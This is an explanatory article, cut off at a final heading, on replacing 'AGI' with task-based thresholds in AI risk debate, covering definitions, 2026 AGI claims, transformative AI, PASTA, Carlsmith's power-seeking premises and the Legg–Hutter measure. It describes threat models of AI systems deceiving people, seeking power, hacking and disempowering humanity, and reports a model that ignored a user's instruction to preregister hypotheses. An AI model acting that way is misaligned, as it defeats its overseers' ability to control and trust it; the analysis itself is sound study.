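# Task-based thresholds in place of "AGI" in arguments about AI risk and in AI policy

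## What "AGI" means and what a task-based threshold is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but the term has no agreed definition. Several AI companies have made AGI their goal, and people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe long described the danger as something that would come with AGI. Many of these people now name particular abilities instead, such as doing AI research without human help or helping a novice build a biological weapon. A task-based threshold is a specific level of such an ability that someone believes would raise the risk or call for action once an AI system reached it.

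### Five definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud gave one of the earliest definitions of AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He defined it as AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, quotes his definition.

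The term caught on a few years later among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to get back to the original goal of broadly capable machines.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also described AGI more loosely as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both definitions in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter"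 doesn't specify which humans the systems are compared with, at what tasks, or with which tools.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced a single threshold for AGI with a grid. It classifies systems as narrow or general and grades their performance from "Emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). They classified the ChatGPT and Gemini of that time as general systems at the "Emerging" level. Scientific American points out that the paper does not specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must manage before it counts as general.

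François Chollet, who devised a series of tests called ARC-AGI, thinks that skill at tasks is the wrong thing to measure, because a system can gain it by memorising. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and the practice it has had. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

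METR's own working definition of AGI requires AI to be able to take over nearly all non-physical work, do it as well as an expert would, and sustain a complicated project over several months. The same briefing lists definitions that don't involve testing ability, such as $100 billion in profits (a figure reportedly taken from Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI) or 10% growth in world GDP.

These definitions differ in more than strictness, as an imagined system called Clerk shows. Clerk writes software, drafts contracts, keeps accounts and reads medical scans better than most professionals, and it can work alone for two or three days. In this example, desk work of this kind makes up more than half of what employers pay for. But Clerk has no body, and it loses track of projects that last several months. It also can't learn an unfamiliar trade from a handful of examples, as a new employee can,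 so its makers have to retrain it on thousands.

| Definition | What decides the matter | Does Clerk qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Use in almost any industrial or military role that needs a human mind | No: unfamiliar roles and long operations defeat it |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Beating people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Yes, if three days alone is "highly autonomous" |
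| Google DeepMind, 2023 | Breadth of tasks, and level of skill on them | "Competent" or better on its trades; overall, it depends on how much weight testers give to learning new skills |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | No |
| METR | Expert performance on nearly all non-physical work, including months-long projects | No |

Now suppose that Clerk's makers fix its trouble with long projects and add the remaining desk jobs one by one. Clerk would then meet METR's definition but still not Chollet's. A system with the opposite profile, able to learn anything as fast as a bright child but not yet trained in any job, would meet Chollet's definition but not the one in OpenAI's charter. The five definitions can't be ordered from easy to hard so that any system meeting one also meets all the easier ones.

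Real AI systems are uneven in the same way. They are very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easier, which is usually called jaggedness. An older version of this observation, from before the term was used, is Moravec's paradox (1988), that what is easy for people is often hard for machines and vice versa.

The gaps have moved as the systems have improved. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to find an open question in his field and write a paper on it. The model picked a sound question (what happens to company registrations when the filing fee changes), found public data and a natural experiment, and produced work that Mollick rated above what he expects from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism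 with a new analysis and cut nothing. Although he had asked it to register its hypotheses in advance, it did not, and it wrote some of the plans after seeing earlier results. This is one user's trial, and Mollick says no human has fully checked the findings. The weaknesses he reports are now in judgement and taste, which are hard to test, rather than in simple errors. He calls the result "Jagged AGI".

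### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer much as an office worker does. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But Brockman offered this as a personal belief and left others to decide whether Astra qualified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying "I think we're there." Brockman added that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted.

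Over the following weekend, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the processors OpenAI used to train Astra, and Huang mentioned bringing 400,000 more online in the same post. Shortly before the post, he had called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. Brockman replied to Huang that the AGI era was beginning whether one dated it from "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

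Neither man defined AGI or named a test to settle the matter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) made that point within a week, and added that no generally accepted test exists. The researcher Gary Marcus accused Huang of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed a test of ten very different tasks, and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra can do one or two.

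Brockman pointed to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model had reached human parity on the benchmark. But ARC Prize also wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The two statements are consistent. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a top score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the world outside them.

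Other verdicts followed from each person's existing definition of AGI, so people could disagree about whether Astra is AGI while agreeing about what it can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while those early models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since its early days, does not call today's systems AGI because they must read nearly the whole internet to learn what they know. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot.

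Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI was "sort of" here, that it was an "irrelevant marketing term", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. Walsh agreed that it was a marketing term, but thought it mattered a lot to a company that has to keep raising money.

By late November the argument had moved to "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond people at most or all cognitive tasks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* records the reply of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, though most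 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same day that superintelligence "is arriving", but he also named an ability to watch for, warning that AI could soon conduct AI research on its own. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control if that process ran without limits. On 1 December, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, Altman promised that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe, a claim that ranks the models without naming a task they could do.

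### The parts of a threshold

OpenAI gave Astra a second label in the same week as Brockman's declaration, and it works differently. Astra is the first model that the company has rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safeguards to the risks a model presents. The rating shows the four parts of a task-based threshold:

- a task: finding and exploiting security flaws that nobody knew about
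- a level of performance: doing so across well-protected systems, without step-by-step human guidance
- the conditions of the test: the tools, time, computing power and help that the model has
- a consequence: in this case OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, restricted the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, and made the general version refuse advanced cyber tasks.

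The test conditions are the easiest part of a threshold to overlook, but they can decide whether a model meets it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reduces them to the phrase "under the right conditions". On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's plain supporting software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's earlier reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines this gap. A threshold of 80% on that test would need to name the software, because the model would pass with one kind and fail with the other.

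Brockman attached no consequence to the AGI label, while OpenAI's cyber threshold has one and covers a narrower task. These are the practical differences between the two labels, and they are differences of degree. METR's definition of AGI already contains a task and a level, and lacks only the test conditions and the consequence. OpenAI's cyber threshold still depends on judgment, because somebody has to decide what "well-protected" means, as they do with "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter.

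Four kinds of threshold recur in arguments about AI risk. One is transformative AI, which is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky promoted the term when he led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The definition, quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, is meant to include systems that lack many human abilities.

One kind of threshold is the point at which AI automates scientific research, including designing, building and testing better AI. Karnofsky's version is PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", in which one AI system or many together do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

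A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability in a named field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's "critical" rating is one example.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. This measurement becomes a threshold only when someone picks a length and says what should happen when a model reaches it.

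### Two readings of the change

AI ethics scholars have long objected that AGI is undefined and untestable, that it wrongly assumes a single scale of intelligence, and that it serves the interests of the companies that use the term. When people who warned about AGI instead name a specific task and level of performance, these scholars can see this as a concession that the term did not specify what to look for.

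The second form of the question is whether the change shows that the risk argument never needed AGI. On this reading, the danger always came from particular things AI might do, and "AGI" was shorthand for a system able to do them. METR's briefing partly supports this reading. It lists biological weapons, cyberattack, mass persuasion and loss of human control among the risks of AGI, then notes that systems short of AGI could pose all of them "to lesser degrees". But if less general systems can pose only lesser versions of these dangers, the risk argument still depends partly on generality.

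The two readings can both be partly true, because the ethics critique is about a concept and the risk argument is about a danger. Someone who fears engineered pandemics can accept that no test will ever detect AGI without weakening their argument, which depends only on a system that helps to engineer a pathogen. Accepting this would do more to weaken the argument of someone who fears machines that out-plan people in every field at once.

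## The view that the risk argument never needed AGI

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe tell critics of AGI that their argument doesn't need the word. They can cite writers who deliberately avoided it, the first in 2016, and a six-premise argument that AI could disempower humanity in which AGI is not a premise. But these writers keep returning to breadth of ability, usually when they need a precise test or a forecast.

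### Transformative AI

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving, was preparing to make AI risk one of its priorities. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained what sort of AI it had in mind. He thought that his rough definition of transformative AI, by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions:

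- it can do everything that human scientists would do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a change
- it can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages
- it is itself the technology that drives the change, such as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

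Karnofsky explained that such AI could lack many human abilities, because its impact could come from the few fields in which it beats people. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Another makes surveillance far cheaper by interpreting huge amounts of data with little human labour. Neither system has to be a superintelligence or AGI, which he defined, using Wikipedia's wording at the time, as a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can.

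Karnofsky gave two reasons for wanting a broader term than AGI. Narrower systems could pose risks that differ from those of superintelligence but still deserve attention. His forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years also depended on there being many routes to it, including some that would not reproduce most of what a human brain does. He did not complain that AGI was undefined or that intelligence isn't one quantity. This is good evidence for the view because it shows a funder moving away from AGI for reasons with no obvious connection to the ethics critique. But the post only covers what Open Philanthropy would look out for, and Karnofsky left how such AI might do harm to later posts.

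In 2019 his colleague Luke Muehlhauser admitted, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who came across the new term's definition understandably misunderstood it. They took it to mean the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which is usually a much smaller change. To show the size he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. His charts showed a much larger change after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

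*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observed that AGI and similar terms focus most of the concern on human-like or very general systems, and that some scholars were starting to prefer "transformative AI". But *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, another version of the same paper, called the newer term "poorly defined and often used ambiguously". Some people used it to mean a change like electricity, and others used it to mean a change like the invention of farming.

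A deeper difficulty is that the definition is based on an effect. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a reference page on a site for AI safety researchers, says this distinguishes the term from AGI and superintelligence, which refer to abilities. Nobody can test whether a model meets the definition before the revolution has happened, and even afterwards people could disagree. The world economy grew by a larger factor between 1940 and 2020 than between 1760 and 1840, and computers contributed to that growth, so someone could argue that ordinary software already qualifies.

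Karnofsky's detailed definition solves only part of this problem. The conditions about scientists and about surveillance and weapons both refer to a great change that comes later, so an observer still has to wait. An observer could check only the condition about jobs and wages beforehand, and that is also the one that requires broad ability. Clerk, the imagined office system that counts as AGI under OpenAI's charter, would meet it too if it cost no more than human staff, because the desk work Clerk does makes up more than half of what employers pay for. So the part of "transformative AI" that works best as a threshold is very close to one of the definitions of AGI.

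### PASTA

Karnofsky next described the AI by the work it would do. His 2021 *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* introduced PASTA, his term for AI that automates science and technology. He wrote that he was partly trying to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI. He thought that something narrower than AGI, "as PASTA might be", would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

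Karnofsky's sketch of how PASTA might come about mostly describes a collection of systems. Developers train different AIs for different jobs, such as writing papers, criticising blueprints or designing manufacturing processes, using records of people doing those jobs. They train other AIs to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and these judgments help train the AIs that write papers. "Manager" AIs divide up the work. Companies build these systems at different times and for their own commercial reasons, until some set of them can do all the work in science and technology that used to require people.

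He argued that progress could then become explosive. Today the supply of human minds limits the rate of new ideas, and the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves, and some of their ideas would be about making more and better PASTA systems, which would then have more ideas.

The danger comes from training by trial and error, which rewards results, and developers can't read a system's objectives from the numbers inside its neural network. Karnofsky imagined a system that is rewarded whenever it gains control of more electric power, because gaining electric power often accompanies developing new technology or making money. It might end up pursuing electric power for its own sake, and nobody would notice until it was already powerful. Such systems might deceive people, outnumber them, hack critical systems or develop better weapons. People could also use those weapons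 for their own purposes, without any misaligned AI.

This argument doesn't require one machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks, but it does require AIs that together cover a wide range of tasks. "All the human activities needed" for faster science include reading, arguing, planning experiments and managing other researchers. Karnofsky also expected some of the AIs to pick up generic abilities, such as learning from a textbook, and then to learn a particular science about as efficiently as a person does. That is close to Chollet's definition of AGI. A large enough set of specialists would still count as PASTA, so the definition doesn't require AGI, but Karnofsky's account of how PASTA would be developed relies on general learning.

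PASTA is also defined as AI that does the work needed to speed up science, with no minimum speedup. Laboratories might go from 90% automated to 99% over many years, reaching PASTA at familiar growth rates and without an explosion. Karnofsky's feedback loop is a reason to expect faster growth, but it concerns the effects of PASTA, so someone who rejects it can still agree that PASTA has arrived. A usable threshold would have to name a rate of progress, and other writers' growth models and measurements of automated research are relevant to choosing one.

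### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then also at Open Philanthropy, set out the risk argument in numbered steps, which makes it possible to check each one for AGI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it is that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently disempowered humanity. He considered systems with three properties:

- advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion
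- agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world
- strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people, or from stopping them turning it off.

Planning and strategic awareness matter because power is useful for nearly any objective. A system that plans and understands this has a reason to seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plans ahead but models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith called systems with all three properties "APS systems" (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He then estimated the probability of each of his premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

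| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | What the premise compares or measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | AI against the best humans, on tasks that give power |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | The usefulness of planning systems against that of other software |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | The difficulty of two engineering projects |
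| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | Damage |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | The power of AI systems against that of people |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The value of possible futures |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Some reviewers thought the method produced low numbers. *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objected that the method lists the steps to a catastrophe, when one could instead ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from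 power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that long chains of premises raise this sort of problem, and pointed to an appendix that uses fewer premises. The dispute affects the estimate of the risk, but not whether the argument needs AGI.

The word AGI appears in none of the six premises. Carlsmith says that advanced capability doesn't require AGI, "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and he allows many smaller systems working together to count as one system. In a footnote he observes that "AGI" sometimes just means "you know, the big AI thing". A system can be AGI without being an APS system, or an APS system without being AGI. Clerk is AGI by the charter's definition but probably isn't an APS system, because doing accounts better than most accountants isn't the same as beating the best humans at something that brings power. An AI that could out-hack and out-persuade anyone, and that knew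 who could shut it down, would be an APS system even if it were hopeless at accounts and medical scans.

Still, strategic awareness requires some breadth, because the system's model of the real world has to be "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" for planning about power. This excludes a pure specialist, but it requires much less than AGI, since the system has to understand many things without necessarily being good at doing them.

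The premise about incentives depends more heavily on breadth. Carlsmith lists reasons why an automated economy might not use APS systems at all. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, and specialised systems may do better without them, as factory workers do better when they specialise. If narrow tools could do all the work that gives people power, companies would have little reason to build APS systems, and this argument would fail. His 80% estimate therefore rests partly on the assumption that some very valuable work goes better with a system that understands the world broadly. Anyone who says the risk argument has nothing to do with generality has to account for this premise.

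The premises about engineering difficulty and damage make no such assumption, since one compares two ways to build the same kind of system and the other measures damage in dollars. The premise about disempowerment does compare AI with humanity, but in power rather than intelligence, and some critics of all capability thresholds build on that distinction. This premise also has to compensate for the low capability threshold in the first premise. Carlsmith deliberately chose a capability that he thought was necessary but not sufficient for the danger. He had never heard of a threshold that was both, and doubted that there was one. He warned that some APS systems might not threaten anyone, even collectively. Someone who thinks APS systems are nearly certain to arrive should therefore allow, in the premise about disempowerment, for the chance that they are too weak to take over. The last premise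 is a value judgment and hardly involves AI.

Carlsmith's formal argument contains neither AGI nor a single scale of intelligence, but in the informal picture that precedes it, he says that building agents "much more intelligent than humans" is playing with fire. He answers the objection that intelligence has many dimensions by comparing it to the quality of a house. Many things make a house good to live in, but a mansion can still be better than a shack. He says readers who dislike the word "intelligent" may substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating.

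This answer works when one thing is better than another in almost every respect, but not when each has different strengths, as with a cottage with a garden and a flat near the station. Comparing jagged AI systems with people is more like comparing those two homes. Carlsmith concedes in another footnote that his background picture may require "fuller automation of human cognitive abilities" than his premises do. A reader can accept the premises and reject the picture, but would then lose one of the intuitive reasons for taking the premises seriously.

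Carlsmith also turns to generality when he wants precision or evidence. If he had to give an exact threshold, he would choose machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, although he doesn't think the danger requires it. Alongside his 65% estimate for the first premise, he cites forecasts of transformative AI, of the first AGI, and of machines that beat workers at every task. The inference is reasonable, because if a demanding condition is likely to be met, a weaker one is too. But the 2021 case for expecting these systems by 2070 therefore relied partly on forecasts about general AI.

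### The substitutes of 2025 and 2026

More recent writers name abilities that governments could act on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a national security policy for advanced AI. They wrote that people use the term "AGI" in too many ways for it to help with risk or policy. They also argued that there will be no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, because it is much better at some tasks than others. In their view, AI could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes.

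They would base policy on three abilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. They also say what should follow when an AI has a dangerous ability. For example, they argue that developers should not publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of an AI that can create weapons of mass destruction, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. This is more guidance than PASTA provides, though "highly sophisticated" and "expert-level" still need a test.

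However, the same answer keeps the term "superintelligence", which demands more skill than "AGI" at nearly everything. If folding clothes is a problem for "AGI", it is at least as much of a problem for "superintelligence". Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to come from AI that rapidly improves AI, so they may think the gaps would close by then, but they don't argue for this. Later the same year, Hendrycks went back to AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which he wrote with others. The paper defines AGI by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and reduces progress towards it to one score, on which GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%.

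Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, went further in February 2026 while in New Delhi to launch the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. Das, in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, reports him as saying that AGI might have been an exciting idea a few years ago but was now "meaningless". Bengio said that future systems would be very weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands in others, and that the world might already have AI with dangerous abilities without any AGI moment. The safety report gives the example of an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition.

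Bengio's remark only partly supports the view. He said that the AGI moment may never come if AI's abilities stay jagged. This reason for dropping the term depends on how AI has developed, and it would no longer apply if the gaps in those abilities closed. Saying that the concept has become meaningless is also compatible with the risk argument having once used it.

In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when such systems were far off, because everyone knew roughly what direction people meant. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so two people who use the word may be talking about very different machines. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but clearly not human-level.

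She advises anyone who expects AI to change the world abruptly to name the milestone that would do it, and why:

- fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

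Toner's list is more varied than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and not every item is narrower than AGI. "As adaptable as humans" is much the same as Chollet's definition of AGI, which Toner includes in her collection of definitions. She also keeps "superintelligence" to say that AI could become far more capable than it is, because she thinks superintelligence is still distant enough for an imprecise term to be useful. She thinks "AGI" was a good enough term for the risk argument until AI got close, which is different from saying that the argument never needed it.

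Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has worked out the self-sufficiency milestone in the most detail. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a forum post of 5 January, Cotra (2026) disputes the claim that AGI has already arrived, but says this isn't the most interesting thing to fight about and that she tries to avoid the term. Her alternative milestone is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years.

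Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because of its connection with extinction: AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would also destroy themselves. But she adds that AI might take over while it still needed people for physical work, and that nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before adopting safeguards. The milestone also depends on what AIs control, since they might be able to run power stations without being in charge of any. She thinks this makes it a better forecasting target, because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can.

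In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts the forecast, putting the chance within 20 years at under 10% and his median at 50 years. He argues that robots break down and are expensive to repair, and that much of what keeps industry going is knowledge nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, or that AIs will become generally intelligent enough to work things out by experiment.

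That second reply brings generality back, since Cotra's post also says that self-sufficiency would take a "very broad array" of extreme abilities, from mining quartz to inventing new science. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she attributed the enormous changes she thinks possible by 2050 to AI "automating all intellectual activity". Her milestone is concrete and clearly linked to the danger, but it is probably harder to reach than AGI under most definitions. She calls it "pretty late" and expects weaker versions, such as one based on how many people an AI population would still need, to be more useful for policy.

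### What the earlier arguments used

The claim that the argument *never* needed AGI is also a claim about history, and the founding texts don't fit it well. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to far surpass any person at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, put a village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on a scale of minds, with a lot of room above them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about intellects that exceed people in virtually every domain.

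A defender can answer that these writers assumed more generality than they needed. Good's explosion depends only on the ability to design machines, so a system with just that ability might start it. Bostrom divides the strengths of a superintelligence into separate abilities, including hacking, persuasion and technological research, much as Carlsmith does. Yudkowsky's scale is harder to remove from his argument that AI could go from below the human range to far above it with little warning, because that argument makes sense only if minds can be put in something like a single order.

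Carlsmith cites three writers who suggested in 2019 that arguments for catastrophe from misaligned AI had "shifted" or "drifted", though one of them later moved away from that opinion. He agrees that there has been some drift, but says the basic idea has stayed the same for him: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reason to disempower people. He doesn't mention AGI in that statement, but he also doesn't say how broad an agent's abilities must be for it to be very powerful.

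Karnofsky replaced the term "AGI" in 2016, while much of the published ethics critique of it dates from the 2020s, which suggests that AI ethics scholars did not persuade risk writers to drop the term. Objections to ranking minds on one scale are older, however, and Carlsmith's comparison of houses is a reply to one of them. The reasons for avoiding the term have also changed. Karnofsky wanted to include systems that "AGI" left out. Hendrycks and colleagues, and later Toner, objected that people mean different things by "AGI" and that no single moment would count as its arrival, as AI ethics scholars had also been saying.

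## The view that dropping AGI concedes the ethics critique

Even if Karnofsky and other writers on AI risk dropped "AGI" for their own reasons, they may still have conceded AI ethics scholars' point that the word is too vague to use. How much they have conceded depends on which part of the ethics critique is meant. These scholars have argued that intelligence is not a single quantity, that nobody can safety-test a system with no defined use, that AGI is a bad goal for research, and that the term mainly benefits the companies that sell AI. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

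### Intelligence as a single number

Many people rank minds by intelligence without saying what they are measuring. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, tried to say exactly. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, quote a book editor who credits Legg with suggesting the name "artificial general intelligence" in 2002. A few years later, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a formula that gives any agent one score:

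$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, with a technical limit on the total reward. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

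Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and an agent could earn at most 1 in each. The weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned 1 in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. An agent that earned 0.5 in each of the two simpler ones would score about 0.078, 80 times as much.

Legg and Hutter came to the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They ranked it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because that program can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still play well, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

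Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

No program can calculate K for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accepted that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The choice of weights is a more serious problem, because a definition can be correct even if it is hard to apply. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal,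 Legg and Hutter have no reason to give simple environments the most weight.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. But K is in the exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Switching from one reasonable language to another could therefore reverse the ranking of two agents.

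A similar argument about people is much older. Psychologists use "g" for a factor that summarises how far people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that psychologists had mistaken this statistical summary for a real thing in the head, and then ranked people by it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect further objections:

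- The statistics show that a single cause could explain the pattern of scores, but not that it does. For example, reading well helps a child learn arithmetic from a book, which would make both scores rise together without any common ingredient.
- Psychologists check intelligence tests against other intelligence tests. Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that intelligence had come to mean whatever the tests test.
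- "Intelligence" both describes behaviour and approves of it, as "health" does, so anyone who defines it has to decide which behaviour is desirable.

The objection about values applies to the Legg–Hutter formula, but Gould's main objection doesn't, because Legg and Hutter present their score as a summary of performance and don't claim to have found its cause. They wrote that cultures emphasise different abilities, which may make a truly objective comparison of intelligence scores impossible, and that their own definition would face the same weighting problem. Their formula also counts only success at reaching goals, so a machine that efficiently turned the world into paperclips could get a high score. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that intelligence could instead be defined to include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing.

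### Testing a system with no defined use

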